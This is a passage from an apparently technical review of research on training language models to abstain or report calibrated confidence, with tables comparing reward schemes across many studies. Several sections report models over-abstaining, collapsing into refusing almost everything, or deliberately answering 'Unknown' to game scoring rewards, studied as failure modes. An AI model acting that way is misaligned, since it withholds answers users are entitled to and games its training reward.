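|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.48% | 0.08% | 11.44% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 87.61% | 6.13% | 6.25% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 66.7% | 85.78% | 8.16% | 6.05% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83.3% | 81.81% | 12.96% | 5.23% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 95.8% |

Raising λ from 0 to 1 nearly halved the errors and reduced right answers by less than one point. Part of the drop in errors came from better formatting, since malformed responses count as wrong and fell by 1.4 points. Raising λ from 5 to 10 removed only 2.5 points of errors but lost 19 points of right answers. These figures may slightly overstate the models' performance, because Mohamadi and colleagues used the same problems to choose which stage of each training run to report.

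### Whether the models sit at their thresholds

At λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, and the model's selective accuracy on MATH is 93%. These figures don't show that the model is well calibrated or that it is overcautious. Selective accuracy is an average over the questions the model answers, so a model that follows the rule exactly can score well above its threshold. A model could also exceed 50% on these problems without any judgment about when to abstain, since the model with no penalty already has a selective accuracy of 88.6%.

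The problems that the models declined provide better evidence. The λ = 1 model abstained at least half the time on 154 problems, and the model with no penalty got 33.6% of its attempts at these right. The λ = 10 model abstained that often on 878 problems, and the model with no penalty got 75.2% of its attempts at those right. Both percentages are below the abstaining models' thresholds, as are those for λ = 2 and λ = 5. But these are averages too, and very hard problems could lower them enough to obscure some problems that a model should have answered.

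Comparing models with neighboring values of λ tests the threshold more directly. If the λ = 5 and λ = 10 models both followed their rules, the problems that only the λ = 5 model answers would have chances of success between 83.3% and 90.9%. From λ = 5 to λ = 10, right answers fell by 18.96 percentage points and wrong answers by 2.48, so about 88.4% of the answers given up were right. The table repeats this calculation for each neighboring pair, and for a set of models that Mohamadi and colleagues trained on MedMCQA, a collection of medical entrance exam questions.

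| Change in λ | Expected range | MATH | Medical exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0–50% | 14.4% | 39.3% |
| 1 to 2 | 50–66.7% | 90.1% | 48.9% |
| 2 to 5 | 66.7–83.3% | 82.9% | 69.4% |
| 5 to 10 | 83.3–90.9% | 88.4% | about 87% |

Six of the eight figures fall within the range, and a seventh misses it by about a point. The eighth is for the step from λ = 1 to λ = 2 on MATH, where the answers that the more cautious model withheld were mostly right. Consistent with this, the λ = 1 model narrowly outscores the λ = 2 model on MATH when an error loses two points. The step involves only 2% of responses, so chance differences between the two training runs could explain the exception.

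This test is rough because separately trained models differ in ability as well as caution, but it is decent evidence that fixed penalties put models near their implied thresholds when training goes well. The medical models are more convincing, since a model that always answers gets only 50.1% of the medical questions right and so can't reach a high threshold without abstaining. The λ = 5 model answered just 7% of them, with a selective accuracy of 87.0%. On a second medical exam, with much longer questions that it hadn't trained on, its selective accuracy was 85.7%.

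### Passing questions to less cautious models

Mohamadi and colleagues also use abstentions to route questions. In their cascade, the λ = 10 model sees every question first. If it abstains, the question goes to the λ = 5 model, and so on down to the model with no penalty. The cascade returns the first answer it gets. On MATH, adding one model at a time gives:

| Models used | Right | Abstained | Wrong | Average queries |
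|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 10 | 62.85% | 34.39% | 2.75% | 1.00 |
| 10, 5 | 82.62% | 12.01% | 5.37% | 1.34 |
| 10, 5, 2 | 86.69% | 7.08% | 6.23% | 1.46 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1 | 88.54% | 4.60% | 6.86% | 1.53 |
| 10, 5, 2, 1, 0 | 89.97% | 0.07% | 9.96% | 1.58 |

The full cascade gets more problems right and fewer wrong than the model with no penalty does alone. Taking the most common of 16 answers from that model does slightly better, at 91.05% right, but needs ten times as many queries. On the puzzles, the cascade solves 88.1% and gets 11.5% wrong, using 2.2 queries on average.

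Each added model also reintroduces errors. The last one adds 1.4 percentage points of right answers and 3.1 of wrong ones, which lowers the average score if an error loses even half a point. A user who needs the 91% threshold does best to stop after the first model, which averages +0.35 per problem with a ten-point penalty, compared with −0.10 for the full cascade.

Asking the same model again can also work. When Mohamadi and colleagues let the λ = 1 puzzle model try up to 64 times, stopping once it gave an answer, the share of puzzles it solved rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5%, and errors roughly doubled, to about 7%. The model with no penalty solved only 88% with majority voting. Many of the abstentions were therefore on puzzles that the λ = 1 model could solve with a different line of reasoning. In 59% of the 44 abstentions that Mohamadi and colleagues read,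 the model cited time or effort, with remarks such as "This is taking too long".

### Declining questions the model can answer

Whether an abstention is wasteful depends on the threshold. The λ = 10 model, whose threshold is 90.9%, always declined one puzzle that the model with no penalty solved 87.5% of the time. This was reasonable because 87.5% is below the threshold. The λ = 1 model, whose threshold is 50%, was probably too cautious when it declined another puzzle in 53% of attempts, since the model with no penalty solved that puzzle 84% of the time.

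Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, looked for the same problem in factual questions. They took questions on which Llama-3-8B had said "I don't know", sampled more responses, and graded the ones that contained an answer. For many questions these answers were mostly wrong. For some they were right more than half the time, and for a few almost always. (They left out questions where every new response was an abstention, so the sample leans toward questions the model is willing to try.)

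A fixed reward pays the same for all these abstentions. Zhang and colleagues instead set the reward separately for each question, using the other responses in the group. They start by treating every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, update on the right and wrong answers, and compute the chance that the model's success rate is below 50%. The reward is

0.5 × (2 × that chance − 1).

The bridge question had four right answers and five wrong, so the chance is 62% and abstaining earns 0.12 points. With eight right and one wrong, the chance is 1% and abstaining loses 0.49 points. The break-even point stays near 50%, but a clear mistake in either direction now loses more points.

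They also changed the reward for answering by subtracting half the squared gap between the outcome and the average probability of the response's tokens. This increases the penalty for confident errors. At 90% confidence, the reward is 0.995 for a right answer and −1.405 for a wrong one, which by itself raises the threshold from 50% to about 59%.

Zhang and colleagues report that their models made fewer errors than TruthRL models and were right more often when they answered. Both measures can improve simply because a model abstains more. Dividing the share of questions a model got wrong by the share of its answers that were wrong gives its coverage, shown here with the net score, right answers minus wrong ones in percentage points:

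| Model and questions | Coverage, TruthRL | Coverage, CalibraRL | Net score, TruthRL | Net score, CalibraRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 53% | 39% | 14.3 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 87% | 76% | 49.4 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, HotpotQA | 47% | 36% | 1.8 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 57% | 54% | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, TriviaQA | 79% | 79% | 40.4 | 47.8 |
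| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 47% | 45% | 0.5 | 7.8 |

On Qwen, the method raised the net score on all three sets with nearly the same coverage. On Llama, it made fewer errors mostly by answering fewer questions, and the average net score didn't change. This was partly due to the question-level reward, which was meant to discourage needless abstention but increased abstention overall. When Zhang and colleagues replaced it with a fixed 0, Llama's coverage on Natural Questions was 45% instead of 39%.

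Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, adjust for difficulty in a similar way. If a share s of the attempts in a group are right, they want abstaining to earn 1 − 2s, which is positive on hard questions and negative on easy ones. Putting this into the reward would make the model learn less from its rare right answers on hard questions. Suppose a group of eight has one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions. With the usual rewards, the average is −0.25 and the right answer's advantage is 1.25 before any division. One of the four attempts is right, so abstaining would earn 0.5, which raises the average to 0 and lowers that advantage to 1. Pan and colleagues therefore compute the advantages with the usual rewards, then add 1 − 2s to those of the abstentions.

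The gains were small. On AbstentionBench, a benchmark made up largely of unanswerable questions, their Llama model beat the one trained with the TruthRL reward on 17 of 31 datasets, about what chance would give. Each result comes from a single training run. A weaker version of the adjustment did much worse than both the full adjustment and no adjustment, but this may well be noise.

*To Answer or to Abstain* applies a question-level reward to search agents. Abstaining earns less on questions the agent often answers correctly. The calculation treats any success rate below 5% as 5% so that the agent doesn't give up on hard questions too early.

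### When the model never tries abstaining

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the model produces. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) encountered this limit with Granite-3.3-2B on MATH. Before training, the model used the "I don't know" option in only 0.03% of its responses. At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight responses contains an abstention. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the model never abstained, and got 66% right and 34% wrong.

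To fix this, Jha and colleagues first taught the model to abstain, through supervised training on medical questions with a random 30% of the answers replaced by "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with an abstention reward of −0.5, the model declined 39% of the MATH problems, got 35% right and got 26% wrong. Jha and colleagues point out that this is half the errors of the untrained model. But the model did worse than the one that never abstained. Its selective accuracy was 57%, against 66%, and its average reward was −0.105, when always answering with 66% accuracy would have earned +0.32. It had learned to abstain, but not which problems to abstain on. Replacing only the answers that the model had got wrong led to even worse results, with 21.3% right and 33.7% wrong. Jha and colleagues suspect that this put too many abstentions into the supervised data.

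### Collapse into universal abstention

Too much abstention early in training can be hard to undo. *KARL* (2026) explains that, with TruthRL's rewards of 1, 0 and −1, the model stops learning from a question once every response in its group is "I don't know".

Many training runs include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from the original model. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows why this penalty may not rescue a model that is collapsing into abstention, even though the original model usually answers. If the model answers with probability a, the gradients from the reward and the KL penalty both contain the factor a(1 − a). Both gradients therefore shrink as the model stops answering. The factor is 0.25 at a = 0.5 and about 0.001 at a = 0.001.

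In their theory, collapse can happen only if answering every question loses points on average, which means the model's overall accuracy is below the threshold. The model must also use the same parameters for different questions, so that caution learned on hard questions carries over to easy ones. Without shared parameters, it would learn the right decision for each question separately.

Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B with a mixture of easy trivia questions, which it usually got right, and hard ones, which it usually got wrong. The model's first token had to be a choice between answering and declining, so they could read the probability of each directly. They tracked 500 easy questions held out of training. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model still got 94–97%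 of them right. In a control run, the only change was to remove the reward signal from the hard questions, and the median stayed at 1.000. This is strong evidence that the hard questions caused the collapse and that the model had lost none of its knowledge. The mixture was designed to meet the theory's conditions, however, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training data would meet them.

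Other experiments fit the accuracy condition fairly well. The first four rows below come from Jha and colleagues and the rest from Mohamadi and colleagues.

| Model and questions | Accuracy when always answering | Threshold | Abstention after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 2B, medical exam | 47% | 50% | 78% |
| Granite 2B, medical exam | 47% | 65% | 100% |
| Qwen3 4B, medical exam | 68% | 50% | 16% |
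| Qwen3 4B, medical exam | 68% | 65% | 41% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, MATH | 88% | 83% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, MATH | 88% | 91% | 34% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, puzzles | 84% | 91% | about 33% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, puzzles | 84% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3 1.7B, medical exam | 50% | 91% | over 99% |

Abstention reached 78% or more only where accuracy was below the threshold. But two models with accuracy below their thresholds abstained only about a third of the time, so falling below the threshold doesn't guarantee collapse. Near-total abstention isn't always a failure either. It may be right in the last row, because even the cautious λ = 5 model got only 87% of its medical answers right, short of the 91% required. The puzzle model at 95% clearly failed, since a better policy was achievable. It is hard to tell whether Granite failed, because Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions.

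Che and colleagues suggest that TruthRL avoided collapse because its training data did not meet the condition for collapse. With retrieved documents, Llama-3.1-8B initially answered 48.8% of CRAG questions correctly and 43.5% incorrectly, so answering already gained points on average.

A model can recover from collapse. In Che and colleagues' tests, a 7-billion-parameter model stopped answering within ten steps, didn't answer for about 6,000 steps, and then recovered on most of the easy questions. Few developers would wait that long, and the average reward is a poor warning sign because it rises toward zero as the model stops making errors.

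GRPO's division by the standard deviation also distorts the threshold. Suppose seven of eight responses abstain and one answers. That answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether an error loses one point or nine. For a model that rarely answers, every penalty therefore acts like a penalty of 1, and the threshold moves to 50%. This doesn't affect TruthRL, whose penalty is already 1, but a model trained with a penalty of 9 for a 90% threshold would learn to answer questions it has a 60% chance of getting right. Discarding groups in which all responses score the same and sampling new ones doesn't prevent collapse either, because the reward's expected effect on the model per sampled response stays the same. Che and colleagues' remedy is to train the model's stated confidence instead and apply the threshold only afterwards.

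## Experiments in which the model states its confidence

Models trained with a fixed penalty sometimes stop answering altogether. One way to avoid this is to have the model answer every question and state its confidence q, while a rule outside the model applies the threshold t. A hospital could then use the same model as a quiz app, but set t at 0.95 instead of 0.2. How well this works depends on how accurate q is.

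### RLCR and its rivals

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the Brier-type reward. For each question, the model writes its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence between 0 and 1. The training set was 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which normally come with two relevant Wikipedia paragraphs and eight irrelevant ones. They removed none, one or both of the relevant paragraphs, each for a third of the questions, and kept eight paragraphs in every prompt. The model could therefore answer some questions from the text, but had to remember or guess the answers to others.

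They compared this model, called RLCR, with one trained for accuracy alone (RLVR) that they simply asked for its confidence. A developer could also leave the RLVR model as it is and get a confidence from somewhere else, so they tried four other sources:

- two separate classifiers, each a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether an answer is right, one with the log score and one with the squared error
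- a linear probe, which is a much simpler predictor that reads the RLVR model's last layer
- the average probability of the tokens in the answer.

In each table cell, the first figure is for HotpotQA and the second is an average over six question sets the models hadn't trained on. The last column is utility averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, which equals half the difference between forced accuracy and the Brier score.

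| Source of confidence | Forced accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.54 | −0.07 / 0.06 |
| RLVR, asked | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.13 / 0.04 |
| RLVR, log-score classifier | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.07 / 0.24 | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.21 / 0.13 |
| RLVR, squared-error classifier | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.09 / 0.33 | 0.65 / 0.60 | 0.21 / 0.11 |
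| RLVR, probe | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.10 / 0.38 | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.20 / 0.08 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.72 / 0.60 | 0.14 / 0.06 |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.03 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.21 / 0.18 |

The RLVR model's ECE of 0.37 equals its error rate, and its AUROC is 0.50, so its stated confidence must have been close to 100% on almost every answer. An outside rule could not use those confidences to decide when to abstain. RLCR cut the ECE to 0.03 and lost less than one point of accuracy.

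On HotpotQA itself, though, RLCR mostly improved the overall level of the model's confidence, and did less to improve how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. A model with RLCR's accuracy that reported 62% confidence for every answer would have a Brier score of 0.235, compared with RLCR's 0.21. Answer-token probabilities separated the RLVR model's right answers from its wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence did for its own answers. Both classifiers matched RLCR's average utility.

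RLCR's advantage appears on the six unfamiliar datasets, which include trivia, school mathematics and graduate-level science. Its AUROC barely fell on these, while the classifiers' AUROC fell to 0.60 or below. RLCR's ECE of 0.21 is still large, as Damani and colleagues acknowledge.

The results were less favorable to RLCR when Damani and colleagues trained on 15,000 mathematics problems instead. On mathematics, RLCR and both classifiers had an ECE of 0.10, but the classifiers had an AUROC of 0.78 and RLCR only 0.67. A short round of supervised training on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1 raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78, but it also reduced accuracy on unfamiliar subjects to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for plain RLCR and 52.5% for RLVR. They suspect that the supervised round made the model forget things. RLCR clearly improves on asking an RLVR model for its confidence,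 but it beat a good separate classifier only in some of these tests. Unlike the classifier, it doesn't require training and running a second large model.

### Does writing about uncertainty help?

RLCR changes the reward and also adds a request for an analysis of uncertainty to the prompt. To separate the two effects, Damani and colleagues gave the RLVR model the analysis prompt and told the RLCR model to skip the analysis. The prompt alone lowered the RLVR model's ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 and used 113 tokens per response instead of 249. On the unfamiliar sets, skipping the analysis raised its ECE from 0.21 to 0.26, slightly above the better classifier's 0.24. Most of the improvement therefore comes from the reward, but RLCR beats the classifier's calibration on the unfamiliar sets only with the written analysis.

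The RLCR experiments also tested whether the model's confidences were consistent with each other. If the model answers the bridge question several times and gives 1931, 1932 and 1933, its confidences in those answers should add up to at most 1, because at most one of them can be right. On HotpotQA, the sums for RLCR were close to 1. On other question sets they tended to exceed 1, though by less than the RLVR model's did.

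Stated confidence can also help choose among several attempts. Damani and colleagues found that weighting each attempt's vote by its confidence gave higher accuracy than a plain majority vote or choosing the single most confident attempt. Wu and colleagues point out that calibration doesn't guarantee this benefit. A model that answers the bridge question correctly in 40% of its attempts could report 40% confidence whichever year it gives. It would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence wouldn't help choose between 1931 and 1932.

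### Confidence from a critic

Wu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They trained one version with the Brier-type reward, which weights all thresholds equally, and another with the log-type reward, which gives more weight to thresholds near 0 and 1.

A third version takes the confidence q from a second network instead of having the model state it. The training algorithm PPO uses this network, called the critic, to predict the reward that a partly written response will eventually earn. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, this prediction estimates the chance of success, and the critic learns it by minimizing squared error, much as it would under the Brier score. Developers normally discard the critic after training, but Wu and colleagues kept it and used its prediction at the last token as q. Because q doesn't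 affect the answering model's reward, the model can't earn more by giving worse answers to make its confidence look better.

The models were tested on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard competition problems, alongside leading models of the time. The leading models were asked to state their confidence but were given no extra training. Average utility is computed as before.

| Model | Forced accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC | Signal-to-noise gain | Average utility |
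|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 68.0% | 0.160 | 0.706 | 0.207 | 0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.4% | 0.431 | 0.699 | 0.071 | 0.08 |
| o4-mini | 52.7% | 0.164 | 0.738 | 0.515 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 29.1% | 0.632 | 0.715 | 0.084 | −0.15 |
| Qwen3-4B, accuracy reward | 36.1% | 0.560 | 0.786 | 0.101 | −0.08 |
| Qwen3-4B, Brier-type reward | 39.5% | 0.177 | 0.902 | 0.802 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3-4B, log-type reward | 36.4% | 0.174 | 0.854 | 1.097 | 0.09 |
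| Qwen3-4B, critic | 38.7% | 0.061 | 0.881 | 1.202 | 0.12 |

On BeyondAIME, none of the three methods lowered accuracy when the model had to answer every problem, compared with the model trained only for accuracy. The small increases may be due to chance, since the test has only 100 problems. The Brier-type and critic models also came close to meeting both conditions for behavioral calibration on this test. On the 2024 AIME, an easier competition, the Brier-type model got 75.5% right when forced to answer, and the accuracy-only model got 70.5%.

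Wu and colleagues emphasize the signal-to-noise gain, a measure that cancels out accuracy. Their small models far exceed GPT-5 on it, but GPT-5 solved many more problems, so its average utility was about twice that of the best small model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy was 15 percentage points higher than the Brier-type model's, but its average utility was lower because it stated close to 100% confidence nearly every time.

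### From mathematics to trivia

Wu and colleagues then tested the models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions unrelated to the models' training. In their abstract, they describe the small model's calibration error as "on par with frontier models including Grok-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro", but their results support only half of that claim.

| Model | Forced accuracy | Smoothed ECE | AUROC | Average utility |
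|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 43.8% | 0.098 | 0.838 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | 30.8% | 0.200 | 0.783 | 0.05 |
| Grok 4 | 49.2% | 0.307 | 0.664 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.5% | 0.451 | 0.556 | 0.05 |
| Qwen3-4B, Brier-type reward | 5.8% | 0.459 | 0.704 | −0.14 |
| Qwen3-4B, critic | 3.1% | 0.665 | 0.734 | −0.25 |
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 6.2% | 0.821 | 0.561 | −0.35 |

The Brier-type model's calibration error of 0.459 is close to Gemini's 0.451, but about 1.5 times Grok 4's 0.307 and more than four times GPT-5's. Matching Gemini isn't much of an achievement, because Gemini's calibration error was almost identical to its error rate, which means it stated full confidence in nearly every answer.

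The small model answered 6% of SimpleQA questions correctly, but its stated confidence averaged about 50%, judging from its accuracy and calibration error. If it had stated 6% confidence in every answer, it would have had almost no calibration error. Wu and colleagues argue that self-assessment should be easiest for very weak and very strong models, and hardest for models with accuracy near 50%. By that argument, this model should have found it easy to assess itself on SimpleQA.

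Although the model trained only on mathematics, its confidence became better at distinguishing right trivia answers from wrong ones, with AUROC rising from 0.561 to 0.704. The overall level of its confidence didn't adapt to trivia, perhaps because it stayed at a level that suited the training problems. Anyone using the model for trivia would first have to rescale q on a sample of graded trivia answers, because its average utility is negative otherwise.

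### Confidence in each step

If one step of a ten-step solution is doubtful, hiding the whole solution also hides nine sound steps. Wu and colleagues therefore trained versions that attach a confidence and a short reason to each step of the final solution. A program can then highlight the steps whose confidence is below the threshold t. Deleting those steps would make the solution incoherent, since later steps depend on earlier ones.

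The training data only records whether the final answer is right, so computing a reward requires combining the step confidences into one number for the whole solution. Wu and colleagues tried two methods, multiplying the confidences and taking the lowest.

Multiplying assumes that errors in different steps are independent, but a wrong solution often contains several. Suppose a ten-step solution is wrong and the model gives 80% to every step. The product is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, which is reasonable for a wrong solution, so training hardly corrects the inflated step confidences. Under the other method, the model can report 11% overall only by giving 11% to some step, which encourages it to find the weakest one.

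GPT-5 judged the steps of the BeyondAIME solutions. The version trained on the lowest step confidence had an AUROC of 0.788 for steps, compared with 0.741 for the version trained on the product and 0.617 before training. For whole solutions, the product version did better, with 0.883 against 0.863. Both step-level results are good given that training used no step labels, but they depend on GPT-5's judgment of very hard mathematics.

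The critic was no use for finding the mistaken step, because its prediction fell only later, when the model discovered a contradiction. This is expected because the critic predicts whether the solution will eventually succeed, not whether the current step is correct.

### Models that give up unasked

A model that must answer every question can still abstain by answering "Unknown." Tan and colleagues found that models learn to do this under some rewards.

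They trained Qwen2.5-3B with 13 rewards on each of four question sets, and two other small models on some of the sets. They left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. The prompt asked for an answer and a confidence, given as a whole number from 0 to 100, and didn't mention abstaining. HotpotQA-Modified is their own version of the set with missing paragraphs, and DeepMath is a collection of hard math problems. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy under four of the rewards.

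| Questions | Accuracy only | Accuracy plus Brier score | Accuracy plus twice the Brier score | Accuracy plus log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMath | 67.4% | 66.8% | 67.1% | 63.4% |
| HotpotQA | 65.7% | 65.0% | 65.1% | 64.7% |
| DeepMath | 42.4% | 40.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| HotpotQA-Modified | 42.0% | 41.7% | 28.6% | 9.5% |

The theory predicts that the last two rewards can favor deliberate errors, and they did on two of the four question sets. Toward the end of training, the model gave responses such as "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. When the reward was only the Brier score or log score, with no point for a correct answer, accuracy fell to almost zero on all four sets.

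On HotpotQA-Modified, accuracy fell proportionally most on the hardest questions. With twice the Brier score, it fell from 63% to 53% on questions with both relevant paragraphs, from 42% to 23% on those with one, and from 21% to 10% on those with neither. A larger model, Qwen3-4B, lost less accuracy. Its overall accuracy on this dataset was 43.7% with the accuracy reward, 37.0% with twice the Brier score, and 33.3% with the log score.

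In effect, these rewards impose an abstention threshold that nobody chose, 0.5 for twice the Brier score and 0.648 for the log score. If a quiz app later set t to 0.2, the model would still answer "Unknown" to questions it could have answered correctly 40% of the time.

The incentive doesn't always take effect. On the hardest third of BigMath, a model trained for accuracy and the model with twice the Brier score both got 32% right, even though that is far below both cut-offs. The damage occurred on the two sets where overall accuracy was well below the hidden thresholds. This resembles the condition that Che and colleagues found for collapse under a fixed penalty, where caution learned on hard questions spreads to easy ones. Caution also spread on DeepMath, where both rewards left accuracy at zero even on the easiest third of questions. A model trained for accuracy got 53% of those right.

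The model kept its accuracy on all four sets when the log score was scaled down by a factor of about 5.3. At this scale, deliberate errors increase the expected reward only when p is below about 0.5%.

### Does the choice among safe rewards matter?

Tan and colleagues also compared rewards that are safe according to the theory. They ordered these from rewards that penalize understated confidence more to rewards that penalize overstated confidence more, with the Brier-type reward in the middle. For a stated confidence q, the last reward gives q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. A developer who fears confident errors might expect this reward to work best.

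The prediction held at the start of the sequence. On BigMath, the model trained for accuracy alone overstated its confidence by 32 percentage points on average, and the next reward reduced that to 18. With the remaining six rewards, the average was within about 4 points of zero. On HotpotQA-Modified, Qwen3-4B overstated its confidence by 15 points with the Brier-type reward and by 18 with the reward that penalizes overstatement most, the opposite of the intended effect. Once a reward penalizes overconfidence at all, its design seems to have only a weak influence.

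Rewards that were safe in theory didn't always preserve accuracy either. On DeepMath, Qwen2.5-3B reached only 26.4% accuracy when trained with the last reward in the sequence, compared with 42.4% when trained with the accuracy reward. The last reward's incentives can't explain this gap, but its large penalties may have made training harder. A wrong answer at the highest allowed confidence loses 4.3 points, while a right one earns at most 1. The other safe rewards kept accuracy within about 3.5 percentage points of the accuracy reward's result on every set.

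A low overall calibration error can also hide large errors that cancel out. With the Brier-type reward on BigMath, Qwen2.5-3B had an ECE of 0.024, but it was underconfident on the easiest third of the problems (95% correct, 86% average confidence) and overconfident on the hardest third (31% correct, 50% average confidence). Users who brought mostly hard problems would therefore see an overconfident model. On HotpotQA, where the training questions varied in difficulty and the test questions were all hard, the model was also overconfident, by 12 points.

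### Training on the ranking

*Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* responds to these difficulties by ignoring the level of confidence and training the ranking directly. Its method, RLSR, uses a reward that targets the area under the risk–coverage curve. The paper reports a substantially better trade-off between risk and coverage than several baselines, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

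This suits a developer who wants to release, for example, the most reliable 60% of answers, but it is less suitable for applying a confidence threshold. Tan and colleagues note that the RLSR reward isn't a proper scoring rule, so it doesn't specifically reward stating 80% confidence when the model is right 80% of the time. An answer with a score of 0.8 might have a 95% or a 40% chance of being right. To apply a threshold of 0.75, the developer would first have to use graded answers to find which score corresponds to 75% accuracy, and repeat this if the questions changed.

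### One confident model or several cautious ones

For a given error penalty, a developer can choose between a model that states its confidence and one trained for that penalty. In theory, the two should make the same decisions. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3.5-4B with the RLCR reward and comparing it with their fixed-penalty models on the same 2,538 MATH problems. For each penalty λ, a rule outside the model hid the RLCR model's answer if its stated confidence was below the matching threshold. The last column shows the fixed-penalty model's lead in points per 100 problems when each error loses λ points.

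| λ (threshold) | Coverage, RLCR | Coverage, fixed penalty | Selective accuracy, RLCR | Selective accuracy, fixed penalty | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (0) | 100% | 99.9% | 88.7% | 88.6% | −0.3 |
| 1 (0.50) | 94.7% | 93.9% | 92.2% | 93.3% | +1.5 |
| 2 (0.67) | 86.8% | 91.8% | 93.3% | 93.4% | +4.4 |
| 5 (0.83) | 86.7% | 87.0% | 93.3% | 94.0% | +4.0 |
| 10 (0.91) | 45.3% | 65.6% | 94.3% | 95.8% | +18.6 |

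The fixed-penalty models did better than RLCR at every penalty above zero. At λ = 10, the fixed-penalty model got 62.9% of the problems right and the RLCR model got 42.7%, though both made nearly the same number of errors.

Mohamadi and colleagues explain that the two methods are equivalent only if the stated confidence is exactly right and both models would give the same answers, and real training guarantees neither. They suggest that RLCR must use part of the model's limited capacity to learn an accurate number for every question, whereas a fixed-penalty model only has to learn whether each question falls above or below a single threshold.

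Their figures make it possible to see where the RLCR model's confidence went wrong. Comparing its results at neighboring thresholds shows how accurate the answers were that the rule hides at one threshold but not at the one below it:

| Stated confidence | Share of responses | Share of these that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 5% | 26% |
| 0.50 to 0.67 | 8% | 80% |
| 0.67 to 0.83 | about 0.1% | – |
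| 0.83 to 0.91 | 41% | 92% |
| 0.91 and above | 45% | 94% |

The model was too modest in two of these ranges. Answers with a confidence between 0.83 and 0.91 were right 92% of the time, so they belonged above the 0.91 threshold, but the rule hid them. Lowering the cut-off to 0.83 at λ = 10 would have raised the model's score and closed about a third of the gap to the fixed-penalty model. At λ = 2, a cut-off of 0.50 would have closed nearly three-quarters of it. (Both corrections use hindsight, since they rely on the test results.)

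The rest of the gap at λ = 10 has to come from how poorly the RLCR model's confidence separates right from wrong answers among its most confident responses, which no choice of cut-off can fix. Almost nine-tenths of its responses had a confidence above 0.83, and the more confident half of these was hardly more accurate than the other half. The fixed-penalty model answered about 66% of the problems and got 96% of those right, a higher accuracy than the RLCR model reached even on its most confident 45%.

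The Brier-type reward gives a model little incentive to correct small errors in its stated confidence. If an answer has a 92% chance of being right and the model says 87%, its expected loss compared with saying 92% is 0.05², or 0.0025 points. A model trained with a fixed penalty of λ = 10 gives up an expected 0.12 points if it declines the same question. The Brier-type reward spreads its incentives evenly over all thresholds, whereas the fixed penalty concentrates them on one. A developer who knows that the threshold will be high could use a reward that gives more weight to high thresholds, but Mohamadi and colleagues didn't test one.

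This comparison favors the fixed-penalty models in one respect, because it uses five separately trained models against a single RLCR model. It also relies on one training run per model and on problems that the model usually solves. The evidence suggests that a fixed-penalty model is the better choice when the penalty is known and high and training doesn't collapse. The RLCR model did only slightly worse at λ = 1 and, unlike the others, can be used at a threshold that wasn't considered during training.

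## Experiments in which the threshold is given in the prompt

If a model could use the confidence threshold t given in its prompt to determine whether to answer, a developer would not need a different model for each penalty or an external rule for when to abstain.

Two early attempts mostly failed. By November 2026, He and colleagues had trained models that adapt to a user's tolerance for risk, although much better on some kinds of question than on others. That month, Rodriguez and Rohrbach (2026) still wrote in *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* that methods that directly learn to abstain cannot adapt in this way.

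### Early attempts

Wu and colleagues call their version Explicit Risk Thresholding. For each training question, they drew a threshold t at random between 0 and 1, put it in the prompt using Kalai and colleagues' wording, and applied the matching penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct with GRPO on mathematics problems and tested it on the 2024 AIME every ten steps, up to step 60.

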